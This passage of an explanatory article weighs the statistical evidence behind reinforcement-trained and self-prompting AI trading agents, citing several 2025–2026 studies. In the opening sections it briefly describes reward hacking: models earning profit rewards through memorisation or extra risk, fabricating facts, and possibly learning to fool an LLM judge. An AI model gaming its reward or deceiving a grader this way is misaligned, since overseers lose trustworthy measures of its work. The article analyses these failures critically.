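Model A's signal-to-noise ratio for one day is 1 ÷ √252, or about 0.06, so its expected t-statistic takes about 1,000 independent trading days, or four years, to reach 2. That much data would test only whether Model A as a whole beats cash. Training a model requires much finer comparisons, such as whether one trade was better than another on the same morning.

Recent systems mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. It also divides each answer's distance from that average by the group's standard deviation, so a day when the scores differ only by luck changes the model about as much as a day when they differ by skill.

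More prompts do not necessarily provide more evidence. Sun and colleagues trained on Chinese market news from July 2024 to June 2025 and paired each day with 15 investing styles, which makes roughly 3,600 examples. But the reward was a ten-day return, and a year has only about 24 non-overlapping ten-day periods, so training repeatedly rewards whatever happened to do well in those periods.

A model without forecasting skill can earn such a reward by memorising the stocks that rose, betting on the market's direction or taking more risk. For example, if an answer picks stocks that move 1.5 times as much as the index and the index rises 3% in ten days, the picks rise 4.5%, so subtracting the index's return still leaves a gain of 1.5 percentage points in the reward.

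Sun and colleagues tried to filter out lucky profits by having a second language model judge the reasoning. It scored whether the news supported the argument, whether the argument led to the chosen stocks and whether the news supported the choice. The average score, s, ranged from 0 to 1. They multiplied profits by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s, so a profit counted three times as much when s was 1 as when it was 0, and a loss counted half as much.

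| July to October 2025 | Untrained model | Trained on returns alone | Trained on returns and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, Chinese stocks | 32.6% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| Return, US stocks | 16.9% | 12.6% | 15.3% |
| Reasoning score, Chinese stocks | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Rate of invented facts, Chinese stocks | 1.9% | 22.5% | 0.1% |

The damage to the reasoning and its repair are both clear, but the returns are much weaker evidence. Over four months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1.7, and the three versions had ratios between 2.8 and 3.0 in China, below the index's 3.3. On US stocks, the untrained model beat every trained version. In the Chinese test, the largest loss from a peak grew from 9.8% for the untrained model to 12.0% for the version trained on both signals, which is consistent with the model having learned to take a little more risk. The index's largest loss was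 4.2%.

Sun and colleagues ran each training method five times, and the Sharpe ratios in China varied by only about 0.07 between runs. Because all five runs traded the same four months, this variation measures how repeatable the training is, not how the models would do in another four months. They also acknowledge that longer training might teach a model to fool the judge.

Other developers also mix rewards. Xiao and colleagues score an answer's structure, evidence and decision, and *Alpha-R1* (2025) combines portfolio results with a language model's assessment of the reasoning. The added scores give the model a steadier training signal, but they share the weakness of any substitute score, since nobody has shown how closely they track long-run profit.

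Li (2026), in *Towards Smarter Trading*, limited the effect of luck in the profit reward. The reward compares an account's value five trading days after a trade with what it would have been without the trade, and compresses large differences. A gain of 2% scores 0.76 and a gain of 5% scores 0.99, so one very good week can't dominate training. Four other rewards cover things such as format and trading rules.

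Li tested a small Llama model on five US stocks for 101 trading days. The trained version returned 1.96%, the untrained one 1.22% and holding the stocks 3.14%. The trained version's Sharpe ratio was slightly lower than the untrained one's, at −0.31 compared with −0.28. Li concludes that training improved the model, but the return on an account with 10% annual volatility would typically vary by about six percentage points over that period.

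### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some systems use a language model's trading results to revise the text it is given, leaving the model itself unchanged. *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of written rules, such as lowering optimistic forecasts by 30% when expected market volatility is high. One agent studies the 20 worst days in a four-month training period and looks for the rules responsible, and another proposes edits. The system keeps an edit if the revised list performs at least about as well as the best list so far in a separate month. After five rounds, the rules stay fixed for a two-month test.

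Three such tests covered 122 trading days and three groups of 16 US stocks. With GPT-4o-mini, the revised rules had an average return of 20.9% and an average Sharpe ratio of 1.83, compared with 0.6% and 0.09 for the original rules. Each group's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the groups were unrelated, the standard error of the average would be about 0.8, and 1.83 would be just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. With GPT-4.1-mini, the same method had an average Sharpe ratio of only 0.87. Chen and colleagues describe their results as "directional out-of-sample evidence" and do not claim statistical significance.

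The system decides whether to keep an edit from one month of results, which is too little. A one-month annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 3.5, so a useless edit has a good chance of passing. The worst days also offer little to learn from, because most of the difference between a bad day and an average one is luck. In the technology group, during the 2025 rally in AI shares, the system changed a rule that discounted stocks that had already moved into one that followed them. The change may be a discovery or just a fit to the market's direction, and 122 days is too short to tell which.

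Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence for their central idea, that small edits to separate rules work better than rewriting a whole prompt. In the technology group, free rewriting turned a gain of 33.2% into a loss of 12.1%, and the two versions' Sharpe ratios differed by 3.3. If the two versions' returns had a correlation of 0.5, that difference would be about 2.3 standard errors.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveTrade*, let a language model rewrite the agent's whole prompt every five trading days, after it reads the agent's decisions and their results. In three of six one-month tests, their system had the best return and Sharpe ratio of the five language-model methods. It did worse than agents with fixed prompts in two others they single out, April 2025 and April 2026. If the five methods were equally good, one chosen in advance would come first in at least three of six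 tests about 10% of the time.

The tests were short enough that one day could decide the result. In January 2025, the system returned 5.1%, and the same agent with a fixed prompt returned 3.3%. More than half of that lead came from the day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, when the system held less of the stock. In a separate 50-day test, the Sharpe ratios were 4.00 and 2.94, a gap of about one standard error even if the two agents' returns had a correlation of 0.9.

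Kim and colleagues also varied how often the prompt changed. Rewriting it daily gave the lowest average Sharpe ratio, 1.92, and rewriting it every five days gave the highest, 3.67. They suggest that daily rewriting reacts to noise. Model A's signal-to-noise ratio supports this explanation, since it is only 0.14 over five days and less than half that over a single day.

### What a few months can settle

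A short record is good evidence about anything that does not depend on the average return. For example, a quarter of daily results is enough to estimate volatility to within about 9%. A single order is enough to show that a model has broken a limit, such as by putting 12% of the account in one stock when the maximum is 10%.

Software faults show up just as fast, as when agents failed to submit their trades in the CLQT test. In Li's experiment, the share of valid orders from a second model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 70.6% to 98.7% after training. That comparison uses about 2,500 decisions for each version (101 days, five stocks and five runs), but the accompanying rise in return from 0.52% to 0.90% could easily be luck.

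Trading costs also vary far less than returns. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, tested a strategy that sells insurance against a fall in the S&P 500 that day, using options on the SPY fund. The strategy passed its basic tests at an assumed cost of 2.5 cents a share but would have failed them at a cost somewhere below 5 cents. A small live account can measure the actual cost, which a backtest can only assume. If the cost of a trade typically varies by two cents, the average over 60 trades will typically be within about a quarter of a cent of the true average.

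Zhang's rule is now to measure costs first, because of problems with three earlier candidates. Two failed when the test doubled a cost that nobody had measured, and the third's final test data was used up based on one night's cost figures.

A large enough loss can also disprove a claim about risk. Suppose a developer presents a model as having a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 and a volatility of 10%, like Model A, and it finishes its first quarter 15% behind cash. The expected result was a gain of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 5%, so the loss is 3.5 standard deviations below expectations. Under a bell curve, a loss at least that large happens in about one quarter in 4,300. A model with no skill and a volatility of 20% would lose at least that much in about one quarter in fifteen. The developer should stop the model and look for oversized positions or a fault. Fat tails make the loss somewhat less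 surprising than the bell curve implies, but hardly enough to make the claim plausible.

### Recording every try

The evidence behind a result also depends on how the developer found it. In the audit of published trading studies, Zhang counted only five papers out of 75 that deducted costs, controlled for leakage and reported a number of tries. Zhang proposes that every study should state six things:

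1. the dates of the test and the number of assets
2. the main model, the date its training text ends and whether the test came later
3. how the study calculated costs, and the cost at which the result would disappear
4. how many strategies, prompts or settings the researchers tried before the one they report
5. a statistic that allows for that number, such as the Deflated Sharpe Ratio
6. a comparison with a benchmark or with chance results from a similar mix of trades

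Readers can calculate the standard error of the Sharpe ratio from the first item, but few will, so it might have helped if Zhang had asked for that figure too.

*Hard to Fool* describes software that collects most of this information automatically. A language model proposes trading rules in a fixed format, and ordinary code tests them. The software rejects near-copies of earlier ideas before they use up a try. It logs every proposal, failure and crash, and each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can delete a failed attempt unnoticed. A rule has to pass every test on one stretch of data and then on a second. The software holds back a third stretch until the end and uses it only once for each candidate. If a developer could adjust a failed rule and retest it on the same data, those data would become part of the search.

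A trading rule proposed by a language model shows why the last step matters. On Mondays and Tuesdays, it sold same-day insurance against falls in QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100.

| Stage | Trades | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First test, January 2024 to August 2025 | 221 | 2.94 |
| Second test, August 2025 to February 2026 | 43 | 3.34 |
| Final test, February to August 2026 | 72 | 0.26 |

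The rule still made a small profit in the final test and passed eight of its nine requirements, but Zhang rejected it. That decision could be wrong, because a six-month ratio has a standard error of 1.4. A rule with a true ratio of 1.5 would score 0.26 or less about a fifth of the time. Using the final data only once protects against approving lucky rules, but it sometimes means rejecting good ones.

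Researchers can also use a log of tries to decide when to stop searching. Gencay plots the best Sharpe ratio found so far against the ratio that luck would produce after the same number of tries. When the ratio from luck rises above the best one found, the latest tries have added more opportunities for luck than evidence of skill.

### Deciding without proof

Trading firms can reasonably argue that they have to decide without proof, since keeping the old model or holding cash is also a decision. Acting only on proof would mean ignoring information they already have.

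Weak information is worth money when it costs a firm little to use. Suppose a firm has the ten unrelated candidates from the earlier example, whose true ratios have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Picking the one with the best three-month record gives an average true ratio of about 0.19, compared with 0 for picking at random. On $100 million at 10% volatility, that is an expected gain of about $1.9 million a year. The winner's measured ratio will be around 3, far higher than the firm can expect in future, but picking it is still better than picking at random.

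Position size should be based on the shrunken estimate of the Sharpe ratio. For an investor who weighs expected return against variance, the best position at a given volatility is proportional to that ratio. Suppose a firm would put $100 million into a model whose true ratio is known to be 1.0. If a new candidate's measured ratio stays at 1.0 as its record grows, the firm would invest about $6 million after three months, $20 million after a year and $50 million after four years. If the measured ratio were 3.0 after three months, the firm would invest about $18 million.

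Starting with a small account sacrifices little information, because the signal-to-noise ratio does not depend on account size. It does reduce profit if the model is good. Running Model A on $10 million instead of $100 million for its first quarter gives up an expected $2.25 million in profit but reduces the standard deviation of the result from $5 million to $0.5 million.

A loss limit further reduces the cost of mistakes. If the firm closes any account that falls 10% behind cash, it will stop Model A in only about 1.5% of quarters, and a model with no skill and twice the stated volatility in about a third of quarters. The firm can check the limit every day without changing these rates, because they already include breaches at any point in the quarter.

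Adding capital in stages works badly for a crash-prone strategy, such as selling insurance against a market fall, because the firm would hold its largest position when the crash came. The firm should limit the size of such a model based on how much its positions would lose in a severe fall, however good its record.

The firm also learns little from a small account about how much its own orders move prices. A model that trades $6 million cheaply may lose its edge at $50 million, so the firm has to measure costs again at every stage. Each measurement usually takes weeks rather than years.
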